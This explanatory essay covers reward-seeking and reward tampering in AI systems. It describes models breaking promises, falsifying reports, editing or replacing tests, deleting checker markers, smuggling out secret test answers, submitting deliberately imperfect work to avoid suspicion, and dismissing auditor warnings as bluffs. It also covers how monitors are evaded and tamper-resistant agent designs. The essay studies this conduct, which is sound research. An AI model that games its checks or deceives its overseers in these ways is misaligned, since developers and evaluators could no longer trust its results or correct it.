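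More varied tasks can change the result. Suppose the model trains on $N$ kinds of task at once, and that reasoning about reward transfers fully between them while local habits don't transfer at all. Every task pushes up the same $z$, so $z$ grows $N$ times as fast, but each habit improves no faster than before. The model that starts at 1 per cent can reach one half within the 500 steps if there are 11 kinds of task, and the model that starts at 0.1 per cent needs about 100, so a starting point ten times lower requires roughly ten times as many kinds of task. *Physics of RL* reports a similar pattern in simulations with up to 10,000 kinds of task, where the number required follows a nearly straight line when plotted against the starting $p$ on logarithmic scales.

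Reasoning about reward can also come to dominate without an initial advantage. If $a$ starts equal to $b$ but improves much faster, it may pull ahead early enough to do so.

The post lists several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including that each attempt either counts as reasoning about reward or doesn't, and that getting better at a task by habit doesn't help the model do that task when it reasons about reward. Some readers pointed out that the post leaves out the drawbacks of such reasoning. If reasoning about reward still relies on a separate skill for each task, training may do better to improve those skills and skip the extra reasoning. Another reader suspected that narrow drives might make the best strategies easier to find. *Physics of RL* proposes settling such questions by building small language models in which researchers can set the skill gap and measure how much transfers.

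One experiment is relevant to the starting $p$. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), trained language models on invented documents about Claude, Anthropic's language model. One set described Claude as prone to maximize its reward, and the other described it as never exploiting its reward. Neither set included examples of the behaviour. In the largest model, the first set increased the share of answers with reward-seeking reasoning from 0.5 to 7.3 per cent. The second increased it to 2.2 per cent, probably because some of its documents presented serving the user as the best way to get reward.

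Ordinary training afterwards removed most of these effects. In a further experiment, Hu and colleagues took models that showed very little reward-seeking after such training and put them through reinforcement learning on a task that encouraged cheating. The models that had learned about a reward-maximizing Claude ended up seeking reward substantially more than the others. The toy model would predict this if the documents had raised the starting $p$ slightly, by too little to show up in ordinary tests.

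### The starting point of human ancestors

The toy model is about neural networks, whose weights training changes directly, whereas selection works only through genes, so the model applies to human evolution only by analogy. Human ancestors had no concept of inclusive fitness, so their starting $p$ for reasoning about it was practically zero. They faced many kinds of task that affected fitness, such as finding food, choosing a mate and raising children. But if $p$ is zero, $z$ doesn't grow, however many kinds of task there are and however useful the reasoning would have been.

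Our ancestors could think about grandchildren, so the obstacle in the toy model would be the skill gap. If their foresight was too poor for planning for grandchildren to work better than following their appetites, $a$ was no greater than $b$, and $p$ would not have grown. A missing concept is a different obstacle because it makes $p$ start at zero.

Both obstacles are weaker for a language model. Its training text includes the concept of a grader, so $p$ starts above zero, and it only needs to predict how a grader will score its current answer. On this account, people's indifference to fitness is weak evidence that language models will be indifferent to their reward.

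### Teaching a model the flaws of its reward model

What a model knows about its grader may have little effect until training gives it a reason to use that knowledge. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues invented 52 flaws that reward models might have, such as preferring recipes with chocolate even when it is wrong for the dish, or marking down answers that recommend seeing a doctor. They then trained a language model on documents that presented these flaws as real discoveries.

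After this stage, the model did not act on the information it had about its grader, and it exploited the flaws about as often as Claude 3.5 Haiku, an ordinary model used for comparison.

The researchers next trained the model to exploit 47 of the flaws, first with examples and then with reinforcement learning. It also began to exploit the other five, although this training had never rewarded it for doing so. In another test, they gave it several news articles, including one that reported a new flaw, such as a preference for text laid out as computer code. When they asked about a different article, the model used that layout in its answer. Learning 47 separate habits would not explain either result.

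The experiment shows that training a model on some of a grader's preferences can produce a general tendency to follow whatever the model believes the grader prefers. It doesn't show that this tendency arises naturally, because Marks and colleagues set out to create it. The model also may not have planned to get high ratings. It learned about all the flaws from similar documents, so training could have taught it to produce any feature it associated with reward models. It would still be a reward-seeker by Højmark and colleagues' definition, because its behaviour depended on what it believed the grader rewarded.

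The researchers had also trained the model to conceal its aim, and then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the aim was. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data identified the aim, but the fourth, which could only chat with the model, failed to identify it.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, looked for reward-seeking that nobody had deliberately put into the model. They tested checkpoints, which are copies saved at different stages of training, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

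Putting the grader's preferences in the prompt was not enough, because the model might not believe them or might recognize a test. In one such attempt, a model sided with the user because it reasoned that graders would reward that.

The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it further on invented articles, memos and papers. Suppose these documents described only a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python. If the model then wrote more of them, it might be trying to satisfy the grader, or it might have concluded that users like them too. So the documents always described someone with the opposite preference as well, either the users of language models or OpenAI's leadership, depending on the set. A fictional European law served as a control.

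The researchers trained two copies of each checkpoint. One copy learned that the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$ while another party $D$ prefers the alternative, $\neg f$. The other copy learned the reverse. If $R$ is the rate at which a copy's answers show the feature, the grader gap is

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

The gap ranges from −100 percentage points for a model that always sides with the other party to 100 for one that always sides with the grader, and it is zero for a model that ignores both. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI models responded, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

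A feature that already appears in 98 per cent of answers can't become much more common, so the researchers often compared odds instead of percentages. They took the natural logarithm of the odds, $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$, for each copy and subtracted one from the other.

They first tested the method on three models they had trained to please a known party. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified that party in all three cases. For example, the model trained to please graders favoured them over users by 81 points on list comprehensions. On three harder sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think they had trained this model less thoroughly, and that the model they started from already favoured graders.

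### Reward-seeking over the o3 run

Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each of four o3 checkpoints, with different beliefs about list comprehensions, quotation marks and the handling of errors. They chose these features because they matter little. The grader gap, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the other party was the users, the leadership or the law.

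When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, with no grader involved, the gap changed much less. If a later checkpoint were simply better at absorbing documents, its sensitivity to the other parties should have grown too. The growth in sensitivity to the grader was strong on two of the four main sets of tasks, and smaller and less certain on the other two.

The researchers then replaced the question of style with one of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then face a coding task that it could finish only by using it. In one set of documents the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership insisted on honesty. In the other set, their preferences were reversed. The copies broke their promise at these rates:

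| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by nearly 70 at the late one.

The late checkpoint usually broke its promise before the researchers changed its beliefs, and it did so about as often after the documents led it to believe that the grader wanted the task finished. The copy that believed the grader valued honesty broke its promise only 9 per cent of the time. An evaluator who saw only that copy might have concluded that the model was trustworthy.

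In one transcript, a late copy recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a serious failure. It reasoned that its grader would probably run the tests, made the promise, and broke it. In a second experiment, the model could succeed only by falsifying a report to regulators. The gap was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

### A model trained to exploit rewards

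The researchers also tested two models that the safety group Redwood Research had trained to write code, with rewards based on tests. Both had learned to pass by editing the test files. Such a model might have learned only that trick, in which case its beliefs about a grader's preferences in Python code should not affect its behaviour.

On short Python tasks, the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had an average grader gap of 86 points for list comprehensions, compared with 33 for the same model without this training. The documents never mentioned test files, so the training seems to have made the model more sensitive to graders in general. The gap for the other model, based on Kimi K2.5, rose only from 2 points to 15. This fits Redwood Research's earlier impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly.

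These results agree with those of Marks and colleagues, who found that training a model to exploit some features of its grader made it respond to other features too. Here, though, the models discovered the exploit themselves during reinforcement learning, rather than being taught a list of flaws.

### How far the results reach

The evidence for a rise during training comes from a single run of one model, mostly on short coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues also had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so another model that showed no gap might still be a reward-seeker. More capable models might notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

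A commenter on the forum post *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* raises further doubts, noting that the researchers did not look inside the model for the mechanism and that it would be strange for OpenAI's leadership to care about a strict company policy on quotation marks. The model might have favoured the grader partly because it found this hard to believe. The commenter also expects safety training to make the model favour the leadership more.

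The objection about strange policies applies to the size of the gap at any one checkpoint. It explains the gap's rise across checkpoints less well, because every checkpoint was trained on the same documents, although later checkpoints might be better at spotting an implausible policy. The objection is also weaker in the honesty experiment, because a company's leadership could quite believably want its models to keep their promises.

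### A reward written into the prompt

Standard training doesn't show language models their reward, but researchers can describe a reward in the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a random odd number, and a stray block of data beside the request indicates that a grader rewards even numbers. A late o3 checkpoint reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. This resembles Hubinger's proposal for an agent that can see in advance what reward each action would bring, except that here the model's only evidence about the reward was the block of data.

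*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) reports many variations on this test. It compares how often an early checkpoint, a late checkpoint and the finished o3 followed the hint instead of the instruction. The late checkpoint consistently followed the hint more often than the other two, although the wording of the instruction made a large difference.

The late checkpoint followed the hint even when the researchers had encoded it in a notoriously unreadable programming language, so that the model had to decode it by reasoning alone. This is evidence against the simplest objection, that the hint is so conspicuous that a model will assume it is there to be used. The model's response also depended on the field's name. During training, it became more likely to follow fields called "score" or "grade", but it did not pursue numbers labelled "cost" or "loss", so it was responding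 to the meaning of the label and not just to the presence of an odd piece of data.

The researchers then told the model that following the hint would be misaligned and that they did not want it to. The late checkpoint still sometimes followed it. It also did so when the prompt stated that auditors would almost certainly check the answer, or that a person would read the reasoning behind any violation. It often reasoned that these threats were bluffs. If a model treats every warning as part of a puzzle, its behaviour is hard to interpret, because it may have concluded that the researchers really want it to follow the hint.

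Critics and defenders of the experiment disagree about what motivated the checkpoint. One critic considers the experiment a fair test of motive, because a schemer, or a model that wanted people to keep using it, would be foolish to expose itself for a reward on a trivial task. The critic concludes that the checkpoint is probably close to a pure seeker of immediate reward. A defender replies that the checkpoint had no safety training, so it had no reason to think that getting caught would have bad consequences. It might also have expected developers to release it anyway, as they often do with models that misbehave in small ways. The checkpoint's reasoning was so long and convoluted that it could support almost any interpretation of its motive.

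The defender is right that the test can't identify the motive. But it can show that the model put an apparent reward above a plain instruction, which makes the model a reward-seeker in the broad sense.

There is a similar dispute over the finished o3, which followed the hint less often, presumably because of its safety training. That training may have made the model less inclined to pursue reward, or it may have taught the model to recognize tests. The defender points out that when o3 ignores the hint, its reasoning often includes long passages about whether someone is testing its alignment. In that case, some of its good behaviour here may depend on its reasoning about what a grader wants.

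### Signs of grader awareness in newer models

A model can also be aware of its grader without mentioning it. Developers have begun to look for this inside their models and report the results in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Højmark and colleagues review several system cards from 2026. Early in its training, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes speculated in its written reasoning about what a grader would check, and adjusted its answers to match. A monitor of the model's internal activity also found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

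A model might consider what its grader wants and still do what the user asked, so thinking about the grader does not show that the model obeys it. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude Fable 5 had different internal representations for tasks that were easier and harder to exploit. Over training, this distinction grew sharper and unspoken reasoning about graders increased. When the researchers suppressed the representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The representation was therefore helping the model to earn reward. In the toy model's terms, this suggests that $a$ was greater than $b$, at least on some tasks, though suppressing part of a network can also do incidental damage.

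A model trains on many tasks that different programs score in different ways. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research argues that enough of these tasks have a single grader to justify speaking of "the grader", and that models both reason about it and search for it. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, o3 checkpoints opened a grading script or searched for one in up to a third of attempts.

Models that search in this way are trying to use what they know to gain read access. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found a more elaborate case when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the task's secret tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos obtained the correct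 answers to a task without permission, then handed in a deliberately imperfect solution because it reasoned that a perfect score would look suspicious if anyone checked.

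## When access to the score leads to tampering

A model that extracts the answers to secret tests has gained read access to its score, but the tests still work as written. Tampering begins when an agent interferes with the process that produces or reports the score.

Designers make assumptions about the process that determines the reward function, such as that nobody else will edit the function and that the agent will not dodge corrections. While these assumptions hold, designers can expect the reward function to match what they want, either already or eventually. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent tampers with its reward function when its actions make one of these assumptions fail. In one of their grid worlds, the function wrongly rewards rocks until the agent walks past a user, who corrects it. An agent that takes a detour around the user is tampering, even though it has not edited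 the function itself.

The definition also covers an agent that manipulates the people whose feedback trains the reward function. In one study, language models trained on user feedback reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 per cent of users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

An agent can also corrupt the reward function's inputs without changing the function itself. Everitt and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose GPS receiver has a bug that makes the car appear to have arrived. Once the car discovers the bug, it stops driving. The function still rewards arrival, but the position it receives no longer depends on where the car is. Taping a picture of a diamond to a camera lens is also tampering, while turning the camera is normal use of the sensor.

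It also matters which copy of the reward changes. The effects at a slot machine would differ as follows.

| What the agent alters | Example | What this affects |
|---|---|---|
| The displayed reward | It jams the display at 1 | What the agent learns within its lifetime |
| The training reward | It raises the total that goes to the training procedure | Which behaviour training strengthens |
| The inputs to either | It drops fake coins into the counter | Whatever depends on the counter, possibly both rewards |

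After training, altering the training reward no longer affects the agent, but a jammed score display can still mislead it. During standard training, altering the reward does change a language model, but the model has no score display to jam.

### A button that jams the display

We can add a button to the ten-pull task, where one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. Pressing the button uses up one pull, gives no reward, and fixes the display at 1 for the rest of the lifetime. The arms still give rewards as before, but the agent can no longer see those rewards.

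An agent that presses the button first has nine pulls left and no way to find the good arm. It earns 9 × 0.5 = 4.5, while the display adds up to 9. It could instead pull twice, press the button, and then stay with the arm that looked better after the first two payouts.

| Policy | Total on the display | Real total |
|---|---|---|
| Press first | 9.00 | 4.50 |
| Pull twice, then press | 8.18 | 5.94 |
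| Never press; stay after a win, switch after a loss | 6.62 | 6.62 |
| Never press; use all the payouts | 7.21 | 7.21 |

If the training procedure counts real payouts, it selects against pressing, because pressing earns 2.12 less than the simple reflex and 2.71 less than the best policy. If it counts displayed payouts, it selects for pressing. No honest policy can match the total that pressing displays, since even an agent that knew the good arm from the start would earn only 8. But pressing gives the higher displayed total only when the lifetime is long enough. With two pulls, pressing first displays 1 and the best honest policy earns 1.18, while with three pulls the totals are 2 and 1.86.

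All of this can happen even if only the training procedure, and not the network, can read the display. Without pressing the button, such a network can only guess, and it earns 5. Pressing still earns 9, so the button adds 4 points, compared with 1.79 for a network that can see its payouts. Read access therefore makes tampering less attractive here, because a network that uses its display loses information by jamming it. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about agents that share their sensors with the reward function. Such agents have some reason to keep the readings accurate if they need them for their own decisions.

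Designers who have to train on the display could check the coins in some lifetimes. If they replace the displayed total with the real one whenever they check, pressing first earns an average of $9 - 4.5q$, where $q$ is the fraction of lifetimes they check. This falls below 7.21 only when they check at least about 40 per cent of lifetimes. If they instead give a score of zero whenever they catch a press, checking 20 per cent is enough.

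The button might also appear only after training, like the third lever in the earlier test of whether an agent wants its display. In that case, selection has neither strengthened nor weakened the tendency to press it. An agent that understands the button will press it if it compares plans by the display's readings, but not if it compares them by coins.

### Tampering by blind evolution

Some evolved programs have corrupted their score even though they never received it and had no way to represent it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' firsthand accounts of such cases.

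GenProg is an evolutionary algorithm that repairs faulty software by changing the code and keeping the versions that score best. In one set of experiments, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly received perfect scores even though they were plainly still broken. One program had deleted the text files when it ran, and the scoring code treated a missing file as a perfect match.

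The programs had write access to the answer files because they ran on the same machine, but they had no read access and no knowledge of the files. A random change made one program delete them, which broke the measurement. Selection had not favoured this deletion either. With the files gone, every other candidate also got a perfect score, so the program that deleted them gained no advantage.

In the other story, selection did build up the tampering. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time, and he wanted to keep them from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured how fast the mutant replicated in a separate test environment, and eliminated it if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to climb.

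Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to recognize these inputs and stop replicating in response, so the test no longer measured how fast they replicated elsewhere. He then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. The organisms next evolved to perform only some of the time the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could replicate faster afterwards. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

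These organisms could tell a test from ordinary life, which gave them a kind of read access, though not to their score. They could cheat because Ofria measured replication in a separate test, while the replication that counted happened elsewhere. Natural selection in the wild has no separate test. A forager could not appear to have surviving grandchildren without having them, although she could falsely trigger the proxies that selection had given her, as people do with virtual reality.

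In another experiment in the collection, networks could read the reward or punishment that followed eating, and had to learn from it within their lifetime which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers hadn't noticed that they were presenting food and poison in strict alternation. Networks evolved that ignored the objects and used their last reward to predict the next one. They exploited a pattern but didn't tamper with the reward, and randomizing the order solved the problem. Lehman and colleagues chose their stories for being surprising, so the collection doesn't show how common either kind of cheating is.

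### Letting a model rewrite its own tests

*Steering RL Training*, a forum post, describes an experiment in which a small language model could tamper with the tests that determined its reward. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, which has about 4 billion weights, on difficult programming problems and rewarded it if its code passed the tests. Each prompt named the function that would run them. In one version of the set-up, the model could replace this function by defining another with the same name in its answer. If the new function did nothing, the answer would count as a pass.

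Nobody told the model about this loophole, and it never saw its reward. Before training, it tried to replace the tests in 0.09 per cent of its answers. The researchers trained copies under different conditions, then tested them all with the loophole open. *Steering RL Training* reports how often each copy's answers passed only because the copy had replaced the tests.

| Condition during training | Rate of false passes afterwards |
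|---|---|
| No training | About 0% |
| Loophole closed | About 0% |
| Loophole open | 79% |
| Loophole open, with a penalty for every false pass | About 0% |
| Loophole open, with every false pass left out of the updates | 0.9% |

The copy that trained with the loophole open is like a slot-machine network trained on the reading from the jammed display. The copy that trained with the loophole closed had access to the button only after training and did not press it. The penalty has much the same effect as counting real payouts. The researchers varied write access and gave no read access in any condition, so this is good evidence that training with write access can produce tampering in a model that can't see its reward.

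The model attempted the loophole in only 0.09 per cent of its answers at the start, but that was enough for training to reinforce it. If each training step used 256 answers, as the stated batch size suggests, an attempt would have appeared about once every four steps. Within 80 to 100 steps, false passes outnumbered correct answers in every run. The model had also learned more than a fixed trick, because it still replaced the tests after the researchers renamed the test function for the final evaluation.

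In another 14 per cent of its answers, the model solved the problem correctly and replaced the tests anyway. This looks more like a habit than a decision to cheat only when necessary. It could also be a precaution in case its solution was wrong.

Some correct answers also replaced the tests. They still earned their reward, so training kept reinforcing test replacement. This probably explains why leaving out false passes worked less well than penalizing them.

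The last two rows of the table come from runs with a monitor that always identified false passes correctly. When the researchers made this monitor wrong 10 per cent of the time, false passes still averaged 15 per cent despite the penalty, and tampering became dominant in one of the three runs. A rough calculation suggests this happened because tampering still earned more reward than an honest attempt on any problem that the model solved less than a fifth of the time. The penalty equalled the reward for a pass, so a false pass earned 0 if the monitor caught it and 1 if it didn't, or 0.1 on average. An honest attempt that succeeded with probability $s$ earned $s - 0.1$ on average, because the monitor also penalized 10 per cent of honest answers.

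A monitor that read the model's internal activity was right only 80 per cent of the time, yet with the penalty it reduced false passes to zero, so accuracy was not the only thing that mattered. When the monitor seemed wrong, it may have been detecting early signs of cheating rather than making random mistakes. In some other runs, the model learned to exploit flaws in its monitor.

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) gave two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, more direct write access to the score by having them grade their own answers on three tasks. When the grade determined the reward, the models raised their grades substantially without becoming more accurate, especially in summarization, where a good answer is harder to define. When the grade no longer affected the reward, most of the inflation disappeared, although the models could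 still be overconfident.

In both experiments, keeping the score out of the model's reach removed most or all of the tampering. Africa and Ting doubt that this will always be enough. A model that understands its situation might inflate its grades for another reason, such as to influence whether developers release it.

### Seeing the scoring code

A model that can inspect the scoring code knows about its score, which may make tampering easier or bring it to mind. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) compares two collections of tasks on which METR tested an early version of OpenAI's o3. The model cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on the first collection and roughly 30 per cent on the second, where it could read the entire scoring function.

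METR suggests that the visible code was easier to get around and may have given the model the idea. But the tasks in the second collection were also harder, and o3 worked through different software. Nobody ran the same tasks with the code visible and then hidden, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the increase came from seeing the code.

Some of o3's methods were gaming and some were tampering. When asked to write a fast program for a graphics processor, o3 wrote one that searched memory for the correct answer, which the scoring system had already calculated, and returned it. The program also disabled a step the scorer needed to measure the running time, which corrupted an input to the score. In another task, o3 redefined equality between values so that every comparison with the correct answer came out true.

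METR was evaluating the model, not training it, so the model received no reward for its scores on these tests. METR explains the cheating as something o3 learned during training on similar tasks. At least in the case of the graphics program, o3 had not misunderstood the request. METR asked it ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, telling the model not to cheat made almost no difference.

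*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) comes closer to a real comparison. It describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code, while an outer loop scores the resulting versions and archives them. One run was meant to stop the agent's language model from inventing the results of tools it hadn't used, such as tests it claimed to have run. The researchers inserted special markers into the record whenever the agent actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, a checking program flagged the result as made up.

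One version of the agent reached the maximum score of 2 after only two modifications by deleting the code that wrote the markers, although the researchers had told it not to change them. The checking program then had nothing to detect, but the underlying problem remained. Another version scored 1.67 through real improvements.

The researchers had kept the checking program out of the agent's sight. They report, without giving figures, that agents cheated more often when they could see it. Hiding it helped, but not enough. The agent could still edit the record that the program relied on, and it could tell from the instruction to leave the markers alone that they mattered. Producing the markers in software that the agent couldn't edit would have prevented this tampering.

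When designers can't close every route to tampering, they can look for signs of it. *EvilGenie* (2025), a set of programming tasks for measuring such cheating, compares three ways to detect it: extra tests hidden from the model, a language model acting as judge, and a check for edits to the test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the extra tests added little. Two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, cheated openly on these tasks.

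It is less clear what developers should do once they catch a model cheating. METR advises them to fix the flaw in the scoring code rather than punish the model, because punishment may teach it to cheat in ways that the monitor misses. In the experiment with Qwen3-4B, some copies did learn to exploit their monitors, which supports this concern. But penalties also worked better in that experiment than anything except closing the loophole.

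### An early experiment and a dispute over seven cases

In 2024, Anthropic reported the first known case of a language model generalizing from minor cheating to editing code presented as computing its reward. Researchers trained the model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave it a new task in which it could edit a file labelled as its reward function. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of these it also got around a test meant to detect such edits. A model without the earlier training never edited the file in 100,000 trials.

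The researchers gave both models write access and told them they were in training, but varied their history of cheating. Later training against flattering people substantially reduced the tampering but didn't eliminate it.

People who read the transcripts objected that many of the edits were innocent. The file contained a function that always returned −10, which could not have been part of a working training system. The model often concluded that the function was broken and tried to repair it, sometimes explaining this to the user. In one of the seven cases counted as successful tampering, the model wanted to replace the constant with a reward for helpful and truthful answers. One critic classified 25 of the edits and judged that 14 had a bad motive and only 6 were both clearly malign and concealed from the user. The researchers later added a note that in several of the seven cases, the model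 was trying to do the task honestly and edited the reward out of confusion.

The objection is correct about motives, and it lowers the rate of deliberate tampering to perhaps a quarter or a half of the published figure. But even by the critics' count, the earlier training made a difference. A quarter of 45 is still about 11 cases, while the other model had none in far more trials.

One commenter argued that even such small rates would be very bad in the training of a real product, since training would strengthen any edit that raised the real reward. The experiment with Qwen3-4B later showed that this can happen. Its model's rate rose to 79 per cent from 0.09 per cent, which is close to the earlier figure of 45 in 32,768, or about 0.14 per cent. But the same commenter thought it very unlikely that developers would let a model interfere directly with its own reward.

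### Showing a model its reward

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) used nearly the same series of tasks but showed models their scores. After each failed attempt, the model received a prompt containing its reward and an instruction to reflect on how it could do better. It then tried again, with its earlier attempts and reflections still in context but no change to its weights.

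In one task, a model could earn a high reward only by editing a checklist to falsely show that it had done research, which corrupts an input to the score. The smallest model, gpt-4o-mini, never edited the checklist in 10,000 single attempts, but it did so in 2 per cent of 512 runs with repeated attempts. Other models almost never edited it in single attempts, but did so in up to 97 per cent of runs with repeated attempts.

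Extra attempts alone can hardly explain this, because 10,000 independent attempts never produced it. But the researchers showed the model its reward and asked it to reflect at the same time. A model that has reported honestly, received a low score and then been asked to improve might reasonably conclude that the user wants something other than honesty. To find out what showing the reward contributes, researchers would have to test each without the other.

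Gpt-4o-mini edited its reward function only after McKee-Reid and colleagues had fine-tuned it on its successful cheating in earlier tasks. Without that training, neither it nor gpt-4o did so, even after seeing a low reward. The fine-tuned model edited the function, though very rarely, in two of the three training runs that used successes from repeated attempts with a visible reward, and never in the three that used successes from single attempts. The comparison is weak because two of the single-attempt runs produced too little successful cheating for the researchers to continue the training. In the final test, every model had only one attempt and no record of earlier rewards.

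*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) seems at first to show models corrupting a reward that they can see. Çağatan and Zhao converted small safety tests into text. In one, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes but can also use a bucket that makes every tomato appear watered. GPT-5-mini earned 13.26 points for tomatoes that appeared watered and 3.41 for tomatoes that really were. Çağatan and Zhao call the first figure the observed reward and describe it as what the agent perceives.

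But the prompts showed the model neither number. They contained the grid, the symbol for the agent and a list of four possible moves, and they didn't mention tomatoes or any other goal. The model could change the inputs to its score and see the altered grid, but it couldn't read the score. Çağatan and Zhao didn't vary any of this. An agent that made full use of the bucket could get about 55 points, so GPT-5-mini used it only a little, and it may have wandered there because it didn't know what it was supposed to do.

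Two results from the same set of tests support this reading. In one game, a Qwen model appeared to accept being shut down, but it had mistaken the shutdown tile for an object to collect. In a boat race, telling another Qwen model its goal raised its score on the intended objective from −9.06 to 21.96. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models directly on the observed reward in some of the games, and the gap between that reward and the score on the intended objective grew. They did not include the tomato game in this training, so nobody knows whether it would have made the models go to the bucket more often.

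### Designing agents that have no reason to tamper

Isolating or encrypting the reward process keeps an agent from accessing its score, but Everitt and colleagues don't expect such barriers to keep stopping increasingly capable agents. They propose changing how an agent evaluates its plans, so that it would gain nothing by tampering even if it could.

In one design, the agent predicts what the world will be like after each plan and scores that prediction with its current reward function. At the slot machine with the button, an agent whose current reward function counts coins would value pressing the button first at 4.5, with nothing added for the jammed display, and honest play at 7.21.

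Their grid world of rocks and diamonds shows how this differs from ordinary reward maximization. The agent can step on tiles that switch the reward for each kind of object between −1 and 1. An ordinary maximizer sets both rewards to 1 and collects everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it observes a reward of 3 at each step, although the intended reward is −1. An agent that scores plans with its present reward function leaves the tiles alone, because changing the function later wouldn't raise a plan's score under the present one.

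The same agent may still avoid the user who would correct its reward function. If it now values rocks, it can foresee that it would stop collecting them once corrected. Everitt and colleagues remove this motive by having the agent plan as if it would always keep its current reward function. The agent then neither seeks nor avoids correction, as long as its reward depends only on the state of the world and nobody else reacts to what its reward function is.

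One proposed solution to corrupted inputs is to reward what the agent believes rather than what its sensors report. A car that had exploited a bug in its GPS receiver would still believe it was far from its destination, so it would keep driving. This works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly; otherwise, the agent can game it.

All these designs are meant for an agent that predicts and compares the results of its plans. They would not have stopped the program that deleted GenProg's answer files, because that program did not make plans. With GenProg, researchers had to change the scoring code or restrict what the programs could do.
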